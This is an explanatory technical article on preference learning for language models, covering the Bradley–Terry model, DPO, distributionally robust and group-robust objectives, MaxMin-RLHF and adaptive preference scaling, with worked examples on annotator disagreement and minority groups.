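# Distributionally robust optimisation and adaptive loss scaling in reinforcement learning from human feedback

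## How rewards are learned from comparisons, and what a robust objective changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A reward model learns from these picks to score outputs, and the system is then trained to produce outputs that score highly. RLHF usually fits a single reward model to everybody's picks, as though all the annotators wanted the same thing with the same strength.

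Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model for the worst case over a range of plausible alternatives to the available data, rather than assuming those data are the right ones. A related technique, adaptive preference scaling, uses the same mathematics to treat some comparisons as clearer than others.

RLHF predates its use in chatbots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each a second or two long, and asked which clip they preferred. They trained a neural network to predict these choices and used its scores to train the agent. The agent needed human feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with its environment. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand, took about an hour of human time.

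*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the three phases usually used for language models. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good examples. Second, they sample two responses to each prompt from that model, ask annotators which is better, and fit the reward model to their choices. Third, they train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

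### From choices to rewards

A pick is a yes or no and a reward is a number, so something has to connect them. The standard connection is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a reward r, and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on differences between rewards, adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't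 change them.

Developers fit the model by adjusting the reward function until the model gives high probability to the choices that people made. For one comparison, the margin m is the reward of the preferred response minus the reward of the rejected one, and the cross-entropy loss is −log σ(m). The loss is 0.69 at a margin of zero, 0.13 at a margin of 2, and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model confidently ranks the wrong response higher. The slope of the loss has size σ(−m), so a comparison has little effect on the fit when the model already gets it right by a wide margin, and nearly the maximum effect when the model gets it badly wrong.

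The last phase maximises the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, normally the model from the end of the first phase. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

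### Direct preference optimisation

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) exploits it to skip the separate reward model. For a given reward, the best policy π is the reference model π₀ with its probabilities tilted towards high-reward responses:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, the equation expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can realistically compute Z(x), which is a sum over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

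−log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

This is the same cross-entropy loss as before, with the language model's own log-probabilities replacing the reward. The margin is everything inside the outer brackets, including β. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines it the same way, but Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, uses the word for the difference in log-ratios before it is multiplied by β.

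Beta sets how much the language model has to change to express a given preference. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the margin between them should be about 0.85. At β = 0.1, a common default, the log-ratios must differ by 8.5, so training has to raise the probability of A relative to B by a factor of about 4,800. Because a response's probability is a product over all its words, small changes to each word's probability can multiply to a factor this large. At β = 1, a factor of 2.3 is enough. Beta also multiplies the gradient, as Kruzhilov shows, so changing it also changes the size of each training step.

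### What a 70/30 split hides

Suppose 100 annotators see the same two answers, and 70 choose A. At a reward difference of d the average loss is −0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d). It is smallest where σ(d) = 0.7, which means

d = log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

Two different populations can produce this number. In a divided population, 70 people would always choose A and 30 would always choose B. In a lukewarm one, each of the 100 people would choose A 70% of the time. The expected labels are the same in both cases, so the fitted reward is too, but it fits individuals differently. In the divided population, the loss is 0.36 for each person who wants A and 1.20 for each person who wants B, while in the lukewarm population it averages 0.61 for each person.

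Training the policy then widens the difference. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability and β is 1, the trained policy produces A 70% of the time and B 30%. At β = 0.1, it produces A about 4,800 times as often as B. The lukewarm population loses little from this, but in the divided population, 30 people almost never see the answer they wanted.

Asking each person twice would tell the populations apart. Everyone in the divided population would repeat their answer, while in the lukewarm one the two answers would match only 58% of the time. However, preference data usually don't record who gave each label. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that no method can learn from anonymous comparisons how responses rank by their average reward across types of people. It also proves that no estimator in a broad class covering most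 practical methods can consistently recover from such data how much the types differ. Knowing that the same person gave two labels is enough to estimate that variance. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a result that pairwise choices cannot identify the full mixture of types, and that annotators would have to rank three or more responses.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when people differ, the single reward ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count. A response's Borda count is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. It measures how often a response wins and largely leaves out how much people care about the result. In the paper's example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly well-off users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an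 American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students lose information that their college place may depend on.

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries tie for the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium ones first, although no type strongly prefers them. On their numbers, medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons against either long or short ones.

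The Borda count ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers showed annotators, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys, using rewards estimated from the answers. Changing the mix of alternatives could alter the ranking in 306 questions and the top choice in 136.

The effect in an actual training run looks smaller than these examples suggest. The same team relabelled a public set of chatbot comparisons using three invented types of user who differed only in the response length they preferred. An ordinary reward model trained on the anonymous labels still agreed with the average reward in 89.6% of test cases, and training on labels where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%. For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. However, differing tastes in length are a mild form of disagreement, and a test scored against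 the average reward cannot detect harm to a minority that the average neglects.

### Four sources of variation

A split vote can have several causes that call for different remedies, but research on robust preference learning does not always distinguish them.

Annotator heterogeneity, the divided population described above, means that people differ systematically in which response they prefer, or how strongly. Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged every pair. They left out cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a mild preference, and annotators still disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Among the disagreements the team coded by hand, verbosity played a part in roughly two in five, and outright errors in the responses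 played a part in 14% and 24% in the two datasets. The coders agreed with each other only moderately, so these shares are rough, but they are evidence against treating a dissenting label as a mistake. The publishers of one of the datasets had originally dropped the most contested pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models scored contested pairs about as decisively as those annotators agreed on, even after training on every annotator's label. This is worse than the 70/30 arithmetic implies, because the arithmetic assumes that the model can fit each pair separately. A real reward model has to generalise across pairs, and apparently it does not learn which ones divide people.

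Label noise occurs when the recorded preference is not the annotator's own, for example because someone clicks the wrong button or a script swaps two columns. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such mistakes should be very rare when one response is far better. With a reward difference of 10, the chance of picking the worse response is about 1 in 22,000. People make mistakes more often than that, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. If the 30 votes for B were all mistakes, the right reward difference would be much larger than 0.85.

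A preference can be weak even when the label is correct and annotators agree. A plain binary label records only which response a person preferred, so it is the same whether they found A very slightly better or found B useless. Some datasets also record strength. In one of the two that Zhang and colleagues studied, annotators marked the preferred response as either slightly or significantly better. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) adds that strength varies between people as well as between pairs, so two annotators can agree on the better answer but differ in how much it matters to them. Standard DPO uses one β for all comparisons, which amounts to treating them all as equally decisive.

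The remaining source of error is a change in the population or prompts after training, which can make the reward model fail even if the labels are accurate, the annotators sincere and the preferences strong. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) focuses mainly on prompts unlike those in the training data, and mentions that human preferences may also drift over time. If the 70/30 split among annotators becomes 40/60 among users, the best reward difference changes from 0.85 to −0.41, and the original data contain no sign of this change.

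In real data these sources mix. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a study of annotator disagreement in language research generally, sorts the causes into the data, the task and the annotator, and emphasises that they interact. For example, an ambiguous text may produce disagreement that follows the annotators' backgrounds. The study also separates systematic from random variation, and a model can potentially learn only the systematic kind. It is impossible to tell from a single binary label which kind produced it.

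### The robust objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution P. DRO minimises the worst average loss over a whole set of distributions:

minimise over θ the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)].

θ stands for the parameters of the reward model or policy, z for a comparison, ℓ for the loss on it, and E_Q for the average over comparisons drawn from the distribution Q. U is the ambiguity set, which contains the distributions the method is meant to be robust to. It usually contains every distribution within some distance of P, called the radius. With a radius of zero, U contains only P and the problem is ordinary training. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

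The choice of distance determines which alternative distributions count as plausible. Three distances are common in work on preferences, and moving from a 70/30 split to a 60/40 split illustrates each.

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Here it is 0.1.

KL divergence is the average, under the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities. Here it is about 0.023. It is infinite if the new distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that had zero probability under the old one, so the distributions within a finite KL divergence of the training data can only reweight the comparisons already in it.

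Wasserstein distance measures the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, with longer moves counting for more. A Wasserstein set can therefore include prompts and responses that are not in the collected data, provided they are similar to ones that are. The designer must first define similarity. If changing a vote for A into a vote for B counts as a distance of 1, the distance between a 70/30 split and a 60/40 split is again 0.1.

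The robust objective can be applied to the 100 annotators using total variation and a radius of 0.1. Whenever the model favours A, votes for B carry the higher loss, so the worst distribution in the set is the one with the most votes for B, which is 60/40. The reward difference that minimises the worst-case loss is d = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, about half the ordinary fit. At a radius of 0.2, the worst case is an even split and the reward difference drops to zero. A larger radius leaves it at zero, because the model already favours neither answer. Kuhn and colleagues describe a close parallel in finance, where a robust investor ends up dividing the money equally among all available assets as the radius of a Wasserstein set grows without limit, just as an investor who knew nothing about the assets would.

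A reward difference of 0.41 is better than 0.85 if users will be more evenly divided than annotators, but worse if the 30 votes were mistakes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the two cases need different methods. DRO prepares for a shift that comes after the decision, so it is pessimistic and minimises the maximum loss over nearby distributions. Robust statistics, an older field, tries to undo contamination that happened before the decision. It can therefore be optimistic and minimise the minimum loss, using the nearby distribution that the model fits best. With the same radius of 0.1, the optimistic method would choose an 80/20 split and a reward difference of 1.39.

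*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) puts these errors in order. Contamination corrupts a clean distribution, a finite dataset is sampled from the corrupted distribution, and the distribution then shifts between that dataset and the conditions of use. DRO suits the later errors, sampling error and shift. Disagreement between people and weak preferences are not in this sequence because they are part of the clean distribution. DRO can still help a minority indirectly, by guarding against distributions in which the minority's share is larger than in the data.

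### Where the ambiguity set can sit

So far, the worst case has changed the balance of votes on one pair. In practice, a designer must choose which part of the problem may vary, and methods called "robust" differ considerably in that choice.

| What may vary | What stays fixed | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of annotator groups | The comparisons within each group | A known group that the average neglects, or a change in who uses the system |
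| The weights on comparisons | The comparisons and their labels | A change in prompts or people when nobody recorded the groups |
| The label on each comparison | The prompts and responses | Slips, swapped labels and doubtful judgements |
| The reward function | The prompts on which the policy trains | Uncertainty about what people want |

Varying the mix of groups requires a record of who belongs to which group. Training then gives more weight to groups with high loss. Varying the weights on comparisons doesn't require this record. Mandal and colleagues, for example, find the worst permissible weights within each small batch of data, then take a training step on the reweighted batch. They apply this method to the reward model, the policy and DPO.

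Placing the uncertainty set on the reward function requires the most care. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reward for one group leaves its predicted choices unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under weak conditions, weighted sums plus a constant are the only ways to combine several groups' rewards that give the same ranking for every reward consistent with the data. Maximising the lowest group's reward is not among them, so a method that does this needs a further convention to put the groups on a common scale. Using the worst group's loss avoids this problem because the loss depends on predicted choices, which do not change when the rewards shift.

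Adaptive preference scaling uses the mathematics of DRO to distinguish strong preferences from weak ones, which a binary label records identically. In *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) define a separate worst case for each comparison, over just two outcomes and subject to a KL limit. The solution gives each comparison its own scale, tau, which divides the margin. A larger tau lets the learned reward difference grow larger. Hong and colleagues call this aim "orthogonal" to distributional robustness, and the method is not designed to protect a minority or prepare for new users.

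## Weighting annotator groups by their loss

A model trained on all annotators' comparisons can fit some groups much better than others. Imai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with ordinary DPO on two public datasets and compared its margins for annotators with different levels of education. Groups that contributed few comparisons tended to have below-average margins. Their low margins had little effect on the average, which counts every comparison equally.

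Group DRO tries to correct this by giving more weight to the recorded groups that the model fits worst. The method predates work on preferences. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used it on classifiers that had learned misleading shortcuts. One of their datasets contained 162,770 photographs of celebrities, but only 1,387 showed blond men, and a hair-colour classifier did badly on them.

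### From the worst mixture to the worst group

The ambiguity set in group DRO contains every mixture of the groups. If P_g is the distribution of data from group g, and the weights α₁, …, α_K are non-negative and add up to one, the set consists of all distributions of the form

α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_K P_K.

There is no radius, so the set includes a population made up entirely of the smallest group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, and a weighted average can never exceed its largest component. The worst mixture therefore puts all its weight on the worst group, and the robust objective becomes

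minimise over θ the largest of L₁(θ), …, L_K(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g.

This objective has no effect on a network large enough to memorise its training data, because every group's training loss goes to zero. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the hair-colour classifier to convergence, ordinary training and group DRO both got 41.1% of the worst group's test photographs right. With a strong penalty on large network weights, which prevented memorisation, ordinary training got 37.8% right and group DRO got 86.7%.

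A simpler remedy is to weight each group by the inverse of its size. With careful tuning of all the methods, inverse-size weighting raised worst-group accuracy on the photographs from 47.8% to 83.3%, and group DRO raised it to 88.9%. On a language task, inverse-size weighting did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%. Small groups are not always the hardest to fit, and fixed weights based on size do not adjust for difficulty.

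### Group-robust DPO

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to preferences by using the DPO loss on each group's comparisons as L_g. The paper abbreviates the method to GRPO, which now more often means group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm. Group-robust DPO needs no reward models, whereas MaxMin-RLHF, also from 2024, fits one to each group and trains the policy on whichever gives it the lowest reward.

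Training directly on the maximum is unstable, because the worst group can change from one step to the next. The equivalent form

minimise over θ the maximum over α of α₁L₁(θ) + … + α_K L_K(θ)

allows the weights to move gradually. It is a zero-sum game in which one player sets the policy's parameters θ to lower the weighted loss and the other sets the weights α to raise it. The algorithm alternates between the two players:

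1. Sample a group with probability equal to its share of the data, sample a comparison from that group, and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η · ℓ · N / N_g), where η is a step size, N the number of comparisons in the dataset and N_g the number from this group.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers ℓ, multiplied by α_g · N / N_g.

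The factor N / N_g cancels the effect of group size. A group with 20% of the data comes up in one step out of five, and its loss is then multiplied by five.

The effect of the losses on the weights accumulates over training. Suppose two groups start with a weight of 0.5 each and have losses of 0.22 and 1.61. With η = 0.5, the first update changes the weights to 1/3 and 2/3. If the losses stay the same, the second changes them to 1/5 and 4/5. A comparison therefore has a large effect on the policy if the policy gets it wrong, as in ordinary DPO, and also if the policy has so far fitted the other comparisons in its group badly.

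Ramesh and colleagues proved that this game has a Nash equilibrium when the policy is log-linear and the reference model gives all responses equal probability. At an equilibrium, changing θ alone cannot lower the weighted loss, and changing α alone cannot raise it. A log-linear policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(θ · φ(x, y)), where the features φ are fixed. A language model has this form if its developers train only the last layer. Under these two conditions, the weighted loss is convex in θ and linear in α, so a classical minimax theorem guarantees the equilibrium. For such policies, ordinary weighted training with some fixed set of weights would give the worst-group solution, and the algorithm finds those weights during training.

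The paper also proves that, after T steps, the worst-group loss of the averaged parameters is within an amount of order 1/√T of the best possible. In this bound, the number of steps needed grows in proportion to N divided by the size of the smallest group.

Neither result applies when all of a language model's layers are trained, because the loss is no longer convex. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss. The best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

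### A conflict between 80% and 20%

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators always prefer answer A, the other 20 always prefer B, and one margin d has to serve both groups. By the same calculation as for the 70/30 split, average training gives

d = log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39.

The loss is 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. Worst-group training minimises the larger of the majority's loss, −log σ(d), and the minority's loss, −log σ(−d). Lowering one raises the other, so the larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at d = 0, where both are 0.69. The equilibrium group weights are 0.5 each.

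Group sizes do not affect the worst-group result. If 99 annotators prefer A and one prefers B, average training gives a margin of log 99 ≈ 4.6, while worst-group training still gives zero. Whoever defines the groups therefore has a lot of power, since any faction listed as its own group can cancel everyone else's preference. In DPO, a margin of zero means that the relative frequency of A and B stays the same as in the reference model, where they may not be equally frequent. With a four-to-one split, average training at β = 0.1 would raise A relative to B by a factor of about a million.

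The published version of group-robust DPO adds the group's name or description to the prompt, so the groups do not have to share a margin. The policy can answer A for one group and B for the other, and both losses can approach zero. Ordinary DPO on the same prompts could achieve this too, since a policy that minimises each group's loss separately also minimises their average and their maximum. Ramesh and colleagues similarly prove that, in the reward-maximising phase of RLHF, maximising the worst group's penalised reward has the same solution as the ordinary objective when the prompt includes the group.

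The weights still matter when groups compete for shared parameters or a limited number of training steps. A group with few or hard-to-learn comparisons falls behind in ordinary training, and a larger weight helps it catch up. The weights therefore correct for unequal data and difficulty, while naming the group in the prompt resolves the conflict.

This solution requires the group's name at deployment. Every training prompt includes one, so the objective doesn't constrain the response to a prompt without it. Developers could ask users for their group or infer it from their account, but a wrong guess would give the user another group's answer. Sagawa and colleagues assumed that group labels are available during training but not at deployment, so their classifiers never received the group as an input. Under that assumption, the two groups of annotators share one margin again, and worst-group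 training sets it to zero.

### Experiments with simulated groups and with five countries

Ramesh and colleagues first used simulated data with two groups, eight possible actions and 300 comparisons. In the main scenario, one group supplied 80% of the data and the other 20%. The groups' comparisons also differed in difficulty, because one group compared actions that were far apart and the other compared neighbouring ones.

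The team compared group-robust DPO with ordinary DPO and DPO with inverse-size weights. They ran the same tests with identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss to keep the policy from becoming overconfident. Over 20 runs, the group-robust versions had the lowest worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group reward error, which is the reward lost by taking the action the learned model ranks first. When the groups differed only in size, inverse-size weights performed almost as well.

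Under the published formulas, both groups in this test give every action the same reward. However, the features that describe an action swap places between the groups, so a single set of parameters cannot fit both. The experiment therefore tests unequal data and difficulty rather than conflicting preferences.

A test in the appendix is closer to the 80/20 example because the groups have different rewards and the policy cannot tell them apart. When the groups differed in difficulty, group-robust DPO again had the lowest worst-group reward error. Group-robust IPO overfitted and had a larger error than ordinary IPO.

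To test on real opinions, the team fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They used five countries, each with between 309 (China) and 712 (Japan) questions. Each prompt named a country and asked for the opinion of its people. The preferred response was the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

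Over five runs, group-robust IPO gave the worst-fitted country lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO did, and narrowed the gap between the best and worst countries. Most of the extra weight went to two countries that the model had already fitted badly before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, so a lack of data cannot explain its poor fit.

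This is fairly weak evidence that the adaptive weights are needed. The experiment on countries had no baseline with fixed weights, and the paper reports no average across countries, so it is unclear how much performance on the other countries suffered. The test set was a tenth of the data, or about 31 questions for China. Ramesh and colleagues themselves say that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly difficult.

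The experiment also removed disagreement within countries. An answer chosen by 51% of people counted as the preferred response just as much as one chosen by 95%. Using individual votes would not solve this, because a group's loss is an average. A country divided 80/20 would get a margin of log 4, and its minority would have the same loss of 1.61 as before. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) proposes a method for matching the spread of opinion inside a group and notes that there has been little research on this problem. Smaller groups would be more uniform, but each would have fewer comparisons to learn from.

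### Groups with noisy labels

A group's loss can be high because the model fits the group worse than it could, or because no model could predict its labels well. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, give an example in which DRO makes the wrong choice because it doesn't distinguish the two. One source of data always produces the number 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A single estimate, either 0.3 or 0.6, must be used for both. The estimate 0.3 has an expected squared error of 0.04 on the first source and 0.29 on the second, while 0.6 has errors of 0.25 and 0.26. DRO picks 0.6 because its worst error is lower, even though this reduces the error on the noisy source by only 0.03 and increases it on the clean source by 0.21.

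The same can happen with preferences. Suppose a careful group chooses A 90% of the time, a careless group clicks at random, and the model assigns both the same margin. Training on the careful group alone would give a margin of log 9 ≈ 2.20 and a loss of 0.33. The careless group's loss is lowest at a margin of zero, where it is 0.69. At any positive margin its loss is higher than the careful group's, so worst-group training sets the margin to zero and, at equilibrium, gives the careful group zero weight. This holds even if the careless annotators supply only 1% of the data. The simulations by Ramesh and colleagues could not reveal the problem, because their labels always favoured the action with the higher reward.

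Putting the group in the prompt only partly helps. Each group gets its own margin, but the careless group's loss stays at 0.69 and its weight keeps growing. Once the careful group's loss is below 0.69, reducing it further does not improve the objective. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, object to group-robust DPO on these grounds, because a group whose loss is below the maximum can still be far from the lowest loss it could achieve. A group that is sincerely and evenly divided also has a loss of 0.69, so the size of the loss does not show whether the votes are careless.

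Agarwal and Zhang subtract each group's lowest achievable loss before looking for the worst group. When the careful and careless annotators share a margin, this gives a margin of about 0.92 and leaves each group's loss 0.10 above its minimum. The subtraction changes nothing in the 80/20 conflict, because each group could reach a loss of zero on its own. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) adopts the same remedy for groups of patients who have had different medical tests, since a model may be unable to predict as well from fewer test results.

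Subtracting each group's minimum loss requires an estimate of that minimum, which is hard to get for a small group. It can also lead to a worse choice of model. In another of Agarwal and Zhang's examples, one model has losses of 0.5 and 0.9 on two groups, while another has losses of just over 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting the minimum losses favours the first model for a negligible gain on the first group, while ordinary DRO favours the second, more balanced model.

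### The cost to the average

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that worst-group training can reduce average performance, and they propose a compromise:

(1 − χ) · (μ₁L₁ + … + μ_K L_K) + χ · max(L₁, …, L_K).

The developer chooses the weights μ and a number χ between 0 (average training) and 1 (worst-group training). The results below are for the 80/20 conflict, with μ equal to the groups' shares of the data and a shared margin.

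| Training | Margin in favour of A | Loss of the 80% | Loss of the 20% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (χ = 0) | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| Compromise (χ = 0.25) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Worst group (χ = 1) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The margin reaches zero at χ = 0.375, and larger values make no further difference. In the team's simulations, raising χ lowered the worst group's loss and increased the average loss, as expected. The team does not settle how to choose χ. The drop in average performance may be small in practice. In the tuned comparison on celebrity photographs, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 41 points and lowered average accuracy by two.

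### Later work on groups

Researchers have since used group weighting for other purposes. *FairPO* (2025) applies it to classifiers that assign several labels at once, and *TPO* (2026) combines it with protection against other shifts. In *FinRegQA-EU*, Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model to answer questions about European financial regulation. Ordinary and group-robust DPO both did well and produced the most accurate legal citations of the methods tested. The preferences came from AI judges and deliberately corrupted answers, so the result is not evidence about disagreement between people.

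*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that some groups are harder to fit than others. The study used survey answers to train separate DPO versions of four models for 13 American demographic groups. Within each category, such as education or income, every group had the same number of comparisons. Training improved the models' match to every group's opinions, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened in all five categories, clearly so for politics, gender and marital status. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans before training and improved more for Democrats, which roughly doubled the gap. Equal amounts of data evidently do not produce an equal fit. The study did not test whether weighting would help, and because each group had its own version of the model, the groups did not compete for shared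 parameters.

Brodkey and colleagues address another limitation, that people belong to several groups at once. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, each with little data. Their algorithm learns one policy that accounts for all of a user's memberships, and it compares each group's welfare with what the best single policy for that group would provide. Like group-robust DPO, it needs users' group memberships at deployment.

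The study tested the new algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. It measured distortion, which is the welfare a group would get from its own best fixed mix of coffees divided by the welfare it gets from the learned policy, so lower is better. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the new algorithm and 1.28 with a standard method trained on the whole population. Choosing a coffee at random scored 1.12. The standard method raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-off group would have done better with a random coffee. The study did not compare the algorithm with group-robust DPO.

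No choice of weights can correct a bias that all the groups share. If every group prefers longer answers regardless of quality, every weighted mixture of them will too. *BA-DPO* (2026) addresses such biases and uses group DRO as a baseline, treating each annotator as a group in one of its datasets. Its method requires the developer to specify the biased attribute, such as length or formatting, and removes most of the bias that ordinary DPO learns.

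## Training the policy against the worst of several reward functions

Group-robust DPO requires group labels and measures how well a policy predicts each group's choices. Other methods measure the reward each group would get from the policy. They use several reward functions and train the policy to do well on whichever one currently gives it the worst result. The set of reward functions can be finite, with one for each group of annotators, or continuous, with every reward function close to the learned one.

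### What a single reward costs each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives a lower bound on how much a group loses when the policy follows a single reward. In the 80/20 conflict, a reward model fitted to everyone's labels gives A a probability of 0.8, which is 0.2 from the majority's true probability of 1 and 0.8 from the minority's of 0. In general, with two groups, the fitted model's distance from a group with share η of the data is 1 − η times the distance between the groups.

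The theorem extends this to the trained policy. A group's alignment gap is the penalised reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the policy trained on the single reward. The published bound is

gap ≥ λ · ε · (1 − η) / (64 β² L D²).

Here ε measures, in total variation distance, how much further the group's preferences are from some other group's than any remaining group's are. D bounds the size of the features, λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from them, and L is the reciprocal of the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in fixed features, that data are unlimited, that one group stands farthest from the rest, and that every response has at least some minimum positive probability.

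The exact formula is unreliable because its proof contains two errors. The last step drops a square, so ε(1 − η) should be ε²(1 − η)², which is smaller, and an earlier step leaves out the normalising constants Z(x). The qualitative conclusion still holds and can be justified more simply. Each group's penalised reward has exactly one best policy, so any other policy gives that group a lower penalised reward.

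If two groups have different best policies, no single policy can be best for both. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for a single reward, but this simpler argument applies to any single policy, including the one their method produces. Fitting several reward functions lets the developer choose how to divide the loss between the groups, but does not remove it.

### Inferring the groups and raising the lowest reward

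MaxMin-RLHF does not need to know the groups in advance. It needs to know only which comparisons came from the same annotator, and it infers the groups by expectation-maximisation, a general method for fitting models with hidden categories. The developer picks the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and repeats two steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that annotator's choices together.
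2. Refit each reward model to the comparisons made by the annotators assigned to it.

Several labels per person make the first step much more reliable. Suppose one reward model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.4. After one comparison, the first model is less than twice as likely as the second. After ten, the probabilities of all ten choices are 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028 and 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001, so the first model is about 270 times as likely.

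The second stage trains the policy π on the objective

maximise over π the minimum over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)], minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model.

At each step, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and finds the lowest. It then updates the policy to raise that group's reward, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. As in worst-group training, the algorithm does not use the groups' sizes.

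### Tests with simulated annotators

The first test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive sentiment, and a minority of 20% preferred short responses. A sentiment classifier and a length count supplied the labels. The policy trained on a single reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The paper reports these results only as plots. The two aims are compatible and each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so the test shows that a single reward can neglect a minority even when satisfying it would take little away from the majority.

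The second test used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposing preferences. In the first pair, one group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could understand and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second, one group wanted concise answers and the other wanted thorough ones. In the third, one group wanted friendly, funny answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators.

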